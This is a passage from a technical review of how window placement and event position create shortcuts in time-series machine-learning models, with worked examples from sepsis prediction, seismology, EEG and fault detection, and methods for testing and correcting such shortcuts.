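The best result came from the version with outcome-based prediction times, which no hospital could use. When predictions came every six hours instead, the ranking of the models changed almost completely, and extra trees went from first place to last. The outcome-based times didn't help every model equally, since the difference between the two versions was only 0.021 for XGBoost.

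The model from the first version also treated high oxygen saturation as a sign of coming sepsis, which is backwards. The models from the other three versions shared a different pattern. Lauritsen and colleagues suspect that the choice of prediction times caused the error. Sepsis may be more common at some stages of a hospital stay, whereas the random prediction times for the other patients are spread over the whole stay. Anything that reveals the stage could therefore help the model separate the two groups.

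Lauritsen and colleagues tested each model only in the version on which they had trained it, so they have no equivalent of the middle row in the childbirth table. The gap between 0.906 and 0.756, the best results in the first two versions, therefore doesn't measure how much performance a model loses when it is used on the ward. The task is also harder in the six-hourly version, which counts a patient 14 hours from sepsis as negative, though such a patient must look much like one who is 11 hours away. The first version leaves these cases out.

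Average precision fell far more, from 0.466 in the first version to 0.007 in the second, mostly because positives were rarer. The first version had one positive for every 15 negatives, and the second had one for every 750. The best models scored about 7 times what guessing would score in the first version and 5 times in the second. At staff checks, with one positive for every 244 negatives, the best model scored 0.192, or 47 times what guessing would score.

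### Windows at every decision time

The correction is to draw windows at the times when someone will use the model, and to label each one by what happened next. Suppose, for example, that a company checks 100 pumps daily for 300 days. Ten fail at the end of that time, and the other 90 keep running. Vibration is high for the last 30 days before a failure, and on 1% of all other days. The company wants a warning when a pump will fail within seven days, and the rule is to raise an alarm whenever vibration is high.

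| | One window per pump, seven days before failure, with ten matched healthy pumps | One window per pump per day |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 20 | 30,000 |
| Followed by failure within seven days | 10 | 70 |
| Expected alarms | 10.1 | 597 |
| Correct alarms | 10 | 70 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 12% |

The rule catches every failure in both columns. Of the 527 false alarms in the second column, 297 come from ordinary days with high vibration, few of which were in the small matched sample. The other 230 come from pumps that were going to fail, but not within a week. The first design can't reveal these 230 alarms at any sample size, because it includes no data from failing pumps more than seven days before failure.

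The fixed interval also means that the rise in vibration always comes about 23 days before the end of a 60-day window from a failing pump. A network could learn to compare the vibration at fixed places in the window, and would then miss a pump whose vibration had risen only last week. Daily windows contain the rise at every stage, so a model can also learn that a pump with 25 days of high vibration is closer to failure than one with two, which the company needs to know.

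Yuan and colleagues suggest several ways to get closer to this. One is to keep the case-control design but count back a random time from each diagnosis. This works like random windowing and has a similar limit. The longest time counted back plus the window length must exceed the full time the illness takes to develop. Their example is the London cholera outbreak of 1854, in which Henry Whitehead asked about victims' drinking water over the one to ten days before they died. Cholera takes at most five days to develop, so his interval was long enough. If the disease had been typhoid, which can take 30 days, he could have missed the source.

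Another option is to take several windows from each patient and weight them by how common each stage is. A third is to start every patient at a moment that is known when it arrives, such as a birthday or the first of January. *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models*, from June 2026, does this by using only data from the first 12 hours after admission. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* (Yu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) added a simulated forward-looking trial to its evaluation on past records.

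When windows are taken daily or hourly, neighbouring windows from one patient are nearly identical, so all of a patient's windows have to go into the same split. Positives also become very rare, and developers often discard most of the negatives to speed up training. This is harmless if they discard windows at random and correct the predicted probabilities afterwards. It is harmful if they keep only negatives from patients who never fell ill, because this removes the windows that are close to the event but not yet within the warning period.

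The developer should also end the prediction times for every pump a week before the records stop. If the records stop on day 300, the last week's windows from the surviving pumps have no valid label, because an unrecorded failure on day 303 would make some of them positive. Dropping only the survivors' windows would leave the final week of the dataset with windows only from pumps that failed.

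## Moving the window under a trained model, and retraining with random shifts

A dataset audit shows only what a model could gain from event positions. A shift test checks whether a trained model relies on them. It moves the window around the same event and records how the output changes.

### How to run a shift test

Suppose the window normally starts at time s₀ and the tester starts it at s instead, so the imposed shift is Δ = s − s₀. The event stays at time a in the recording, so its offset, a − s, gets smaller by Δ. Write ô(s) for the offset that the model predicts from the window starting at s. Two measures then describe how a model that locates events responds:

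shift sensitivity = average of |ô(s) − ô(s₀)| / |Δ|

direction agreement = share of windows in which ô(s) − ô(s₀) has the opposite sign to Δ

A model that locates events perfectly scores 1 on both shift sensitivity and direction agreement, and a model that always gives the same offset has a shift sensitivity of 0. The tester needs both measures because shift sensitivity ignores direction. If a prediction moves 0.1 seconds forwards or backwards at random each time the window moves by 0.1 seconds, the shift sensitivity is 1 but the direction agreement is only 0.5.

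For a classifier, the tester plots accuracy against the shift:

A(Δ) = correct answers at shift Δ / windows tested at shift Δ

The curve is flat if the classifier is shift-invariant.

The same trials should appear at every shift, with the event inside every window. For windows of length W that start between s_min and s_max, this requires

s_max ≤ a ≤ s_min + W

If two-second windows start between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after a stimulus, they all include a response that occurs between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds after it, but windows that start after 0.6 seconds exclude a response at 0.6 seconds. If the tester dropped trials only from the windows that excluded their responses, the late windows would contain slower responses on average, and part of the change in the predictions would come from the change of trials.

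The tester also has to recalculate the target for each window. A response 1.3 seconds after the stimulus is 0.8 seconds into a window that starts at 0.5 seconds, but only 0.5 seconds into one that starts at 0.8 seconds. If the target isn't updated, a model that ignores the shift will score better than one that locates the response perfectly. The recording has to extend beyond the standard window, or the shifted windows will contain padding and the model may react to the padding rather than the shift.

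### Which way the ground first moved

An earthquake's first P wave pushes the ground up at some stations and pulls it down at others, and the pattern helps seismologists work out how the fault slipped. CFM (Convolutional First Motion), a network from 2023, classifies the first motion as up or down. Its developers cut 160-sample (1.6-second) windows from 161,198 vertical traces with a known direction in the INSTANCE dataset, always placing the P pick at sample 80. They trained CFM on 141,972 of these windows and tested it on 8,983 from a separate part of Italy, where it classified 97.4% correctly.

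They then shifted all the test windows by the same number of samples, from −20 to +20. A positive shift puts the centre of the window after the pick. Accuracy was highest without a shift and fell to about 50% at +10 samples (a tenth of a second). In the whole collection, 64% of first motions are up, so always answering "up" would probably have done better.

A likely explanation is that CFM uses the direction of motion around the centre of the window. P waves from nearby earthquakes typically take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per cycle, so 0.1 seconds after the pick the ground may be moving the opposite way (half a cycle later) or the original way again (a full cycle later). A mixture of such traces would give an accuracy of around 50%. The averaged curve can't confirm this explanation, but individual traces could. If it is right, CFM's prediction on a clean trace should flip when the window moves by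 half a cycle and flip back after a full cycle.

The developers retrained CFM with shifted windows. For half of the training traces, they added two copies of each, one shifted by 1 to N samples in one direction and one in the other, so half the windows in the enlarged training set were still exactly centred. Accuracy on centred test windows was 97.3% with N = 5 and 97.2% with N = 10. With N = 10, accuracy stayed above 92.4% at shifts of up to 10 samples and did not fall below 75% until the shift reached 17 samples.

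The loss of 0.2 points is about 18 test traces, and a second training run on the same data might well differ by as much. The developers also kept the validation windows centred and used them to decide when to stop training, which favours performance on centred windows.

### Whether reading the centre is a shortcut

Whether relying on position is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task is to determine which way the ground moved at a given pick, the centre of the window marks the pick, and a network that reads the motion there is using the relevant signal. The pick is at sample 80 whether the ground moved up or down, so its position indicates where to look but not which way the ground moved.

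But if the question is which way the earthquake first moved the ground, and the pick may be wrong, reading the centre of the window fails just as a positional shortcut does, because it depends on an offset that never varied in training. This second question seems closer to CFM's intended use, since its developers recommend using it after an automatic picker.

Wrong picks are common enough to matter. When the developers tested a version of CFM on 3,930 traces from western Japan, its output differed from the label on 333. They inspected these traces and found a considerable picking error in 126, or 3% of the test set. Some errors were as large as 35 samples, twice the shift at which the retrained network fell below 75%.

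A wrong pick also affects CFM's preprocessing, which subtracts the average noise before the pick and clips the signal at 20 times the largest noise peak. A shift test that imitates picking errors should therefore run the preprocessing with the wrong pick.

More recent work shows that a network can be accurate without an exact pick. Yu and Cai (2025), in *A Deep-Learning-Based Framework for Focal Mechanism Determination*, trained a first-motion classifier on about 1.1 million Chinese recordings. Their windows are 10.23 seconds long, and in training the arrival was up to 2.56 seconds from the centre. Accuracy was 97.75% with exact picks, 98.06% with pick errors of 0.1 seconds and 98.10% with errors of more than a second. The accuracy of FocMechFlow, an earlier system in their comparison, fell from 98.49% to 84.26% with errors of only 0.1 seconds, although on a different set of earthquakes.

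Oddly, accuracy rose slightly as the picks got worse. Yu and Cai also give separate accuracies for clear and noisy traces, which imply that 56% of the traces counted as clear when the picks were exact but only about 35% when they were off by more than a second. Either the tests used different traces, or the noise measurement used the shifted pick, so a late pick would count part of the earthquake as noise. The main result still holds, since a network that read only the centre could hardly have stayed at 98%. But if the tests used different traces, the small differences between the three accuracies mean little.

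Another option is to predict the arrival and the first motion together, as PhaseNet+ does in *Towards End-to-End Earthquake Monitoring Using a Multitask Deep Learning Model* (2025). In most of the paper's examples where the predicted first motion differed from the analyst's, PhaseNet+ had also predicted a different arrival time, which changed the direction. So the analyst's label depends on the analyst's arrival time too, and even a perfect first-motion network would not match every label.

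### What shift training costs on centred data

CFM lost almost no accuracy on centred windows, but an earlier network lost more. *PolarCAP* (Chakraborty, Quinteros Cartaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a first-motion classifier on 64-sample windows from INSTANCE, then added shifted copies of a fifth of the training traces. The shifts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 samples and a limit of 30. The table shows accuracy on picks as the two datasets supply them.

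| Test data | Centred training windows | With shifted copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, clear traces | 98.19% | 97.65% |
| Italy, noisy traces | 96.22% | 94.24% |
| Southern California, clear traces | 97.53% | 97.78% |
| Southern California, noisy traces | 89.65% | 92.46% |

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the Italian picks were mostly accurate, so the extra tolerance was unnecessary there. On noisy Californian traces, the same training raised accuracy by almost three points. A developer who tested only on held-out Italian data would have rejected the shifts.

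The size of the shifts may explain some of the Italian loss. A 64-sample window has 32 samples on each side of the centre, so a shift of 30 can leave only two samples of the P wave in the window. The network is then trained on labels that it can't infer from the signal. In CFM's longer windows, a shift of 10 samples still left about 70 samples after the arrival.

Shift training can also fail outright. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) tested two convolutional networks on radar recordings of six activities, such as walking, drinking and falling, in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*. They moved the window by up to 20 steps of 4 or 8 milliseconds and scored each recording at its worst shift, which is stricter than averaging over shifts. Accuracy fell from 86% on the original windows to 76% for model A, and from 89% to 77% for model B.

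Training with shifts raised model A's scores on the two tests to 91% and 84%, but model B's dropped to 78% and 70%. Czerkawski and colleagues suspect that model B was too small to learn the more varied data. The test set had only about 440 recordings, but an 11-point drop is too large to result from the choice of recordings. An unlucky training run could still explain part of it.

In one recording of a person picking up an object, model A favoured "sitting down" at shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 steps. Czerkawski and colleagues think the network may have learned features at specific positions. But these shifts are four steps apart, and aliasing would produce the same spacing in a network that keeps one value in four. The error may therefore come from downsampling rather than a bias towards one part of the window.

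They also tried removing the timing from the input. For each speed that the radar measured, they took a Fourier transform over time and kept only the sizes of the components, which hardly change when the recording shifts. Without training on random shifts, model A scored 88% on the original windows and 85% at the worst shift, and model B scored 85% and 86%. This method suits a classifier that only has to identify which activity took place, but it would be useless for a picker because it discards the arrival time.

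Shifting the windows only at test time cannot replace retraining. *Deep Learning Architectures for Code-Modulated Visual Evoked Potentials Detection* (2025) describes using shifts of one to eight samples with networks that decode the brain's response to flickering patterns. Training on shifted copies made the networks more robust, but averaging the scores from several shifted test windows without retraining lowered accuracy and increased the differences between people.

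### Reaction times from brain recordings

Accuracy by shift is usually enough for classifiers. A model that predicts a time needs the other two measures, and *Behavioral Latency as Weak Event-Time Supervision for EEG Reaction-Time Decoding* (Aimoldin, Mussabayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports both. It uses data from the Healthy Brain Network, in which people watched two flickering striped patterns and pressed a button when one began to stand out. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) on 128 channels. The model receives the recording from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after the stimulus and predicts when the person pressed the button.

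Aimoldin and colleagues trained their models on 73,030 trials from 1,221 people, selected model versions on 17,348 trials from 308 other people, and tested on 15,164 trials from another 292. They excluded responses in the first half-second, which come before the window starts. Their main network gives a probability for every 10-millisecond step in the window, and the mean of this distribution is the predicted time.

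They compared six training objectives:

- Cross-entropy rewards the network for matching a bell curve around the button press.
- The three EventNLL objectives treat the button press as a noisy sign of a hidden event in the brain. The mixture version allows for occasional large discrepancies between the two, and the hazard version builds up the probabilities step by step through the window.
- Wasserstein penalises probability according to how far it is from where it should be.
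- The mean-only objective penalises only the error in the final prediction.

The shift test used two-second windows from five-second recordings, with seven start times from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the stimulus. Sensitivity and direction agreement cover only trials with the response inside all seven windows. Each model was then retrained on windows with random starts in the same range. In the table, the first number in each cell is for training on fixed windows and the second is for training with random starts. The error is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true times, so the best constant guess scores 1.

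| Objective | Error, standard window | Error, shifted windows | Shift sensitivity | Direction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.875 → 0.875 | 0.868 → 0.857 | 0.581 → 0.583 | 0.778 → 0.792 |
| EventNLL | 0.877 → 0.877 | 0.869 → 0.859 | 0.584 → 0.617 | 0.774 → 0.794 |
| Mixture EventNLL | 0.874 → 0.873 | 0.866 → 0.858 | 0.602 → 0.625 | 0.773 → 0.793 |
| Hazard EventNLL | 0.878 → 0.881 | 0.869 → 0.861 | 0.562 → 0.589 | 0.769 → 0.793 |
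| Wasserstein | 0.890 → 0.892 | 0.893 → 0.877 | 0.668 → 0.685 | 0.783 → 0.803 |
| Mean only | 0.892 → 0.884 | 0.886 → 0.861 | 0.538 → 0.578 | 0.759 → 0.795 |

Jitter hardly worsened results on the standard window, and it lowered the error on shifted windows for every objective. Its effect on shift sensitivity is less certain. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and for mixture EventNLL the rise in sensitivity of 0.023 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.048 before jitter and 0.031 after. Sensitivity rose for all six objectives, which makes a real effect more plausible, though the six share the same data. The rise in direction agreement is much clearer, since single runs varied by less than 0.01 for mixture EventNLL.

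The architecture made no consistent difference. Aimoldin and colleagues repeated the test on fixed-window versions of three other networks, including one with attention layers. Average sensitivities across all four networks ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The attention network had both the lowest average, with the mean-only objective, and the highest, with mixture EventNLL. It could number the samples in the window, but its results didn't consistently suggest that it was doing so.

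A higher sensitivity also didn't mean a better model. Wasserstein had the highest sensitivity with the main network but was among the worst at predicting reaction times. Aimoldin and colleagues call the sensitivity's distance from 1 an "equivariance gap" for future models to close. The term describes the outputs accurately, but the gap doesn't show that the models rely on position when they shouldn't, because a model with weak evidence should move its prediction by less than the full shift.

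### Why weak evidence lowers sensitivity

Suppose the signal in a window gives a rough reading e of the event's offset, equal to the true offset plus random noise with standard deviation σ. In training, the offsets have mean μ and standard deviation τ. If both distributions are bell curves, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is

ô = μ + λ(e − μ), where λ = 1 / (1 + (σ/τ)²)

The estimate lies between the reading and the average offset, and is closer to the average when the reading is noisier. When the window starts Δ later, the event and the noise around it both move Δ earlier in the window. The reading falls by Δ, so the estimate falls by λΔ. The shift sensitivity is therefore λ, which is below 1 even though the model makes the best possible use of the signal.

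For example, if the training offsets average 1 second, and both the offsets and the noise have a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, then λ is 0.5. With a reading of 1.2 seconds, the best estimate is 1.1 seconds. If the window then starts 0.2 seconds later, the reading and the estimate both fall to 1.0 second, so the estimate moves by half the shift.

Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, confirmed that neural networks shrink their predictions in this way. Ting trained a small network on 1,000 examples of y = 2x, with noise added to x, and measured the slope of its predictions against the true y. The slope was about 0.9 when the spread of x was three times the noise, 0.5 when they were equal, and 0.1 when the spread was 0.3 times the noise. These results match the formula for λ. More data doesn't help, and penalising large weights didn't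 either.

Ting treats the shrinkage as a bias to correct, which makes sense for an astronomer who wants the true relation between two quantities, but shrinkage is the right answer for someone who wants the smallest error on noisy inputs. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) explains this with satellite images and a wealth index. If an image looks like a score of 80, but the model was trained on thousands of places near 70 and only one at 80, it reduces its expected error by predicting a score somewhat closer to 70.

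The EEG models have weak evidence. A constant guess scores 1, and the best model scores 0.874. In the simple model above, the squared normalised error equals 1 − λ, so

λ = 1 − 0.874² ≈ 0.24

An ideally trained model with this error should therefore move its prediction by only about a quarter of the shift. Jitter would raise that fraction slightly. The errors in milliseconds that Aimoldin and colleagues report imply that the reaction times have a standard deviation of about 0.34 seconds. Random starts between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds raise the standard deviation of the offsets only to about 0.38 seconds, which raises λ from 0.24 to 0.28. Even ideal training with this much jitter would leave the sensitivity far below 1, so the small gains in the table are about what one should expect.

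But the measured sensitivity of 0.60 is much higher than 0.24, so weak evidence can't be the whole story. One reason is that the measure ignores direction. Before jitter, 22.7% of mixture EventNLL's predictions failed to move in the right direction. If the wrong-way changes were as large as the right-way ones, the net movement was only

0.602 × (0.773 − 0.227) ≈ 0.33

of the shift. If they were smaller, it was somewhere between 0.33 and 0.60. In the simple model every prediction moves the right way, so the wrong-way changes need another explanation. Each shift brings new signal into the window and removes some at the other end, and it also changes the normalisation, which Aimoldin and colleagues compute separately for each window. Either could change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the timing of the response.

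The other likely reason is that the window may still contain some of the brain's reaction to the stimulus, which changes position as the window shifts. A model can detect this reaction and place its average guess a fixed time after it. Such a model would have a shift sensitivity of 1 even with no evidence about when the person pressed the button. On fixed training windows, the rules "1 second after the window starts" and "1.5 seconds after the stimulus" give the same answer, so a network may learn a blend of the two.

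The errors on shifted windows need a baseline that takes this into account. The seven window starts have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, so the standard deviation of the offsets pooled over all the windows is about 0.39 seconds, if few responses fall outside. A predictor given the start of each window, but using the same average reaction time for everyone, would have an error of 0.34 seconds, or 0.86 when normalised. The models trained with jitter scored about the same as this baseline, between 0.857 and 0.877, so their scores on shifted windows don't show that they can locate the response. They clearly pick up some information about individual trials, though, because they beat a constant guess on the standard window, where the start never varies.

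### Separating weak evidence from reliance on position

The first step is to keep the sign of each change. The tester computes

b = − average of (ô(s) − ô(s₀)) / Δ

on the same trials as before. Random changes then cancel out over many trials instead of adding to the sensitivity.

Next, b needs a benchmark other than 1. Pettersson and colleagues estimate how strongly a model shrinks its predictions by fitting a line,

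prediction = k × truth + m

to held-out data. They then undo the shrinkage by subtracting m and dividing by k. The same line, fitted on the standard window, gives a value to compare with b. If b is close to k, weak evidence is enough to explain the gap. If b is well below k, the model is responding to timing less than its accuracy suggests, and if b is well above k, the tester should look for a landmark.

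In the EEG data, the tester should fit the line separately for each person. Some people are slow on every trial, and a model that recognises them from their brain activity will predict longer times for them wherever the window starts. This raises k when everyone's data is fitted together but does not change b, so without separate fits a low b could look like reliance on position.

A more direct test varies the strength of the evidence. Earthquake recordings suit this test because the tester can add increasing amounts of recorded noise to a clear arrival. For a well-behaved picker, b should be close to 1 on the clear version and fall as the noise grows. If b is 0.6 on an arrival that any analyst could place within a few hundredths of a second, weak evidence can't be the cause. Averaging over all trials would hide the difference between this picker and one that is uncertain only on the noisy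 ones.

When a model outputs a probability for every time step, the tester can also try to remove the effect of the training offsets. By Bayes' rule, dividing the output by the training set's offset distribution, p(o), and rescaling it should leave only the evidence from the signal. In the simple model, the corrected curve peaks at the reading e, so the peak moves by the full shift. If the peak still moves too little on real data, the training offsets affect the model in a way the formula doesn't capture. The correction is unreliable where p(o) is close to zero, and the tester would also need to allow for the broad bell curves that some of the EEG models learn to match.

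Unfamiliar windows can lower sensitivity too. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often approach the best constant guess. For event times, that guess is the position-only baseline. The predictions of a model trained on fixed windows may therefore move too little because shifted windows differ from its training data. The jittered EEG models were trained on the same range of window starts as the test, so unfamiliar windows can't explain their remaining gap.

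If retraining is feasible, the tester can train two copies of a model on the same recordings, cutting the windows early for one and late for the other, and then give both the same test windows. If the training offsets average μ₁ for the first copy and μ₂ for the second, the simple model predicts that their answers will differ by (1 − λ)(μ₁ − μ₂). The difference should almost vanish on clear events. If it doesn't, the copies have learned to rely on position even where the signal would have been enough.

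None of these comparisons rules out that a model is using a landmark, such as the stimulus. To check this in the EEG models, the tester could use trials in which the stimulus appeared but the person never pressed the button. A model that reads the response has no response to locate in these trials, so its prediction should stay near the average training offset as the window moves. If the prediction still follows the shift, the model is measuring time from the stimulus.

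## Experiments in which the shortcut is known in advance

A shift test can show that a model's predictions depend on where the window starts, but often not why. The EEG models might have been hedging because the evidence was weak, or they might have been timing the response from the stimulus. If experimenters know the cue in advance, they can train one model with the cue and one without it, test both models under both conditions, and measure how much accuracy depends on the cue.

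### Four scores for each cue

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, made this comparison with sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. One classifier learned applause only from clips that also contained laughter, and another only from clips without it. The clips for the other four classes were identical. The table gives recall averaged over the target class and the other four.

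| Target and cue | Trained without cue, tested without | Trained without cue, tested with | Trained with cue, tested without | Trained with cue, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.943 |
| Dog, clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.791 |
| Bird, wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.713 | 0.889 |
| Car, male speech | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.767 | 0.897 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.579 | 0.847 |

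Four of the five classifiers trained with a cue did significantly worse without it. The exception was the dog classifier, even though every dog clip in its training set contained a clock, so a regularity in the data doesn't always become a shortcut in the model.

The test clips with and without a cue are different recordings, so one set may be easier. Even the classifier trained without wind scored 0.083 higher on bird clips with wind. Subtracting this from the other classifier's drop of 0.176 leaves 0.093 for the cue itself. For applause, the same correction raises the effect from 0.075 to 0.173. These figures are rough because each class had only 50 test clips. Planting an artificial cue avoids comparing different recordings, because the experimenter can test the same recording with and without it.

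### A spike at the first time step

Ibarra and colleagues planted a spike in 40 two-class datasets from a public archive. They changed the first sample of every training series in one class and left the other class and the test set unaltered. The spike clearly harmed the network in 24 datasets, as measured by test loss. In one case, accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, probably because the network had learned to assign series without a spike to the unaltered class, and no test series had a spike.

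They then tried to detect the shortcut without using test data. For each time step t, they average the gradient of the training loss L with respect to the input over all series in a class, and take its absolute value:

d(t) = | average of ∂L/∂x(t) |

score = largest d(t) / sum of all d(t)

The score is 1 if the whole gradient falls on one time step, and 1/n if it is spread evenly over n steps. With a threshold of 0.15, the score flagged the right class in 19 of the 24 datasets with a planted shortcut and flagged nothing in the 24 originals.

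The margin was thin, though, as one original dataset scored 0.146. Its series have only 24 samples, so an even spread gives a score of 0.042, compared with 0.001 for a series of 900 samples. One threshold can hardly suit both. In one of the missed datasets, planting the spike lowered the score from 0.067 to 0.025. In four others, the score also flagged the class that had no spike. The detection test left out the 16 datasets without clear harm, so it doesn't show whether the score stays low when a network ignores a spike, as the dog classifier ignored the clock.

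Random windowing would make this kind of detection much harder. If the spike were equally likely to land on any of 100 time steps, each step would get about 1% of the average gradient, far below the threshold, even if the network relied on nothing else. The tester would have to align the series on the spike before averaging, and would need to suspect the spike already to do that.

The experiment also doesn't separate the spike's position from its presence, since a network that detects a spike anywhere would do just as well in training. To isolate position, the experimenter could give both classes the same spike, placed early for one class and late for the other.

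### Penalising marked samples

Once someone has identified a cue, they can train the model not to use it. *Right on Time* presents a method for this called RioT. It needs an attribution e(t), which estimates how much each sample contributed to the output. RioT uses integrated gradients, which average the output's gradient along a path from an all-zero series to the real one and multiply the result by the sample's size. A person supplies a mask a(t), which is 1 for samples the model should ignore and 0 elsewhere. The training loss is then

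L = task loss + λ · average over series of Σ [a(t) · e(t)]²

The second term penalises the model for relying on marked samples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a cue with no particular position in time, such as a constant hum, RioT takes the Fourier transform of the attributions and penalises reliance on marked frequencies instead.

In the classification tests, the researchers replaced a stretch of each training series with a sine wave whose frequency depended on the class. The validation and test series had no such waves. The table gives balanced test accuracy, averaged over five runs, for a convolutional network (FCN) and a network built on a pretrained language model (OFA).

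| Dataset | FCN, no cue | FCN, cue | FCN, cue and RioT | OFA, no cue | OFA, cue | OFA, cue and RioT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 99% | 74% | 93% | 98% | 53% | 98% |
| FordA | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% | 50% | 85% |
| FordB | 76% | 63% | 68% | 70% | 52% | 65% |
| Sleep | 62% | 10% | 54% | 64% | 21% | 58% |

RioT recovered much of the loss in most cases, but under favourable conditions. The masks covered exactly the planted waves, and the researchers chose λ on validation data without the cue. A developer whose validation set has the same artefact as the training set would see the penalty lower the validation score, and might well set λ to zero. Clean validation data also helps considerably on its own. On Fault Detection A, using it only to decide when to stop training brought FCN to 91%, almost as high as with RioT, but OFA to only 67%.

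The shortcut in a forecasting test was closer to a positional one. In every second training window, the researchers overwrote the start of the history with the values the model had to forecast, so it could do well by copying from that position. On an energy dataset, this raised the mean squared error of the TiDE network from 0.26 to 1.19, and RioT reduced it to 0.52.

In the production-line dataset P2S, the shortcut is press speed, which occurs naturally in the signal. A force sensor recorded 2,264 strokes of a metal press, half of the runs normal and half with a fault that tore the parts. The press ran at six speeds, and speed changes the force curve whether or not there is a fault. The researchers trained networks on normal runs at the three lowest speeds and faulty runs at the three highest. The test set had the opposite combination, so a network that relied only on speed would misclassify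 every stroke.

FCN scored 66%, so it must also have used some evidence of the fault. An expert marked four stretches of the curve that vary with speed. Penalising two of them raised accuracy to 78%, and penalising all four raised it to 82%. When both classes had the same speeds, FCN scored 95%, but on a different selection of test runs, so speed may not explain the whole remaining gap. The marked stretches also cover about 27% of the curve, including the start and end of the step that shapes the metal. If the fault also changes the force there, the penalty discards good evidence.

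The method always needs someone to find and mark the cue, though perhaps in only a small share of the data. On Fault Detection A, marking 5% of the training series raised FCN from 74% to 88%. In P2S, one mask fits many strokes because a trigger starts each recording at the same point of the stroke and the researchers stretched every recording to 4,096 samples. With random windowing, the mask would need a different position for each recording.

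A mask can cover a click or a splice, but it is of little use when the cue is the event's position, because the only samples to mark would be those of the event itself. Penalising the model for using them would teach it to ignore the event.

### Averaging away a short event

Some models average features over a whole recording before giving one answer, such as how badly a gear tooth is damaged. Wang (2026), in *When Dynamics Models Read the Wrong Time Steps*, shows that this averaging can make a model neglect a short event in favour of a weaker cue that lasts longer. The cue isn't positional, but the example is simple enough to solve exactly and shows how gradients can mislead.

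Suppose a recording has T = 1,000 steps, and the model must estimate a quantity y with a standard deviation of 1. The first channel equals y during a 10-step event and zero otherwise, with added noise of standard deviation s₀ = 1 throughout. In training, the second channel equals γy on the other 990 steps, with γ = 1, plus noise of standard deviation s₁ = 10. In deployment, the second channel contains only noise.

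The model averages each channel over the recording and combines the two averages linearly. With ε as the event's share of the steps, the signal-to-noise ratios of the averages are

S(event) = ε²T / s₀² = 0.1

S = (1 − ε)γ²T / s₁² = 9.9

The best combination has a mean squared error of 1/(1 + 0.1 + 9.9) ≈ 0.09 in training, where always guessing the mean gives 1. In use, its error rises to 1.06, which is worse than guessing the mean. A model that averaged the first channel over just the 10 event steps would have an error of 0.09 both in training and in use, because it would leave out the 990 steps of noise that otherwise obscure the event.

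With these numbers, a gradient map wouldn't reveal that 99% of the usable signal comes from the background. The ratio of the model's sensitivity to the two channels, εs₁²/(γs₀²), is 1, so the map is flat. With s₁ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the errors are the same but the ratio is 0.1, so comparing the channels would reveal the problem.

Wang's correction, called CREST, changes how the model pools its features. It smooths each feature over time, subtracts the result from the original, and selects the time steps with the largest remainder. It then gives extra weight to the difference between those steps and the rest. The selection needs no labels or training, though the rest of the network still has to be trained.

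Wang tested CREST on a simulated gear drive in which damaged gears ran gently during training, so speed predicted damage. When that link was removed, the error was 0.404 with ordinary attention pooling and 0.286 with CREST. Under training conditions, CREST's error was slightly higher, at 0.072 instead of 0.052. CREST also reduced the error from 1.377 to 0.683 in a simulation of impacts against a wall, and from 0.874 to 0.589 on real bearing vibrations under an unfamiliar load.

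Wang also erased parts of the recordings to check what each model was using. Erasing the true events hardly affected the attention model, while erasing the steps CREST had selected ruined CREST's predictions. But CREST depends on the event being brief and the misleading cue being smooth. A trigger click is also brief, so CREST would probably select it too.

### Why attribution maps can miss position

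Attribution maps can reveal a shortcut when the cue occupies its own samples. Bolaños and colleagues masked short segments of audio to find which most affected each classifier, then had language models describe those segments and summarise what recurred. The summaries mentioned laughter and speech for three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, they contained only "continuous sound", so a person would have had to check by listening. The same approach could reveal a landmark such as a trigger click, which a shift test misses.

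A map that highlights samples can't highlight an event's position separately, because the position has no samples of its own. Suppose a picker recognises P waves correctly but reports them only in the first quarter of the window. When it reports one, the map highlights the P wave, just as it would for a picker without this fault. Detecting the fault requires comparing how the picker responds to the same samples at different positions, and a map of one window doesn't include that comparison.

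Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Revisiting LRP*, a study of layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers. This method works backwards through a network and divides its output among the inputs. Existing versions for transformers gave no share to the positional encoding. Bakish and colleagues built a small transformer whose output depends only on position, and showed that these versions assign zero to every input.

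Their remedy is to let the positional encoding receive a share too. In three sizes of one image classifier, it received between 9% and 22% of the total. This works only if position enters through an explicit encoding, because a picker that detects position from zero padding or a recurrent state has no separate positional input to receive a share. A large share also doesn't prove that the picker uses a shortcut, because it needs position to tell that P came before S.

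Attribution maps can fail even when timing is the correct cue. *What about the Latent Space?* (2023) describes simulated series whose class depended on how far their waves were shifted in time (their phase). A convolutional network classified 96% of them correctly, but the maps were uninterpretable. The researchers recommend counterfactuals, which set a series beside a similar one from the other class so that the shifted peak is visible. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) had already reported problems with simpler cues. Many combinations of network and attribution method failed to identify informative regions that the experimenters had planted, although the networks were over 95% accurate.

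### Training alongside a position-only model

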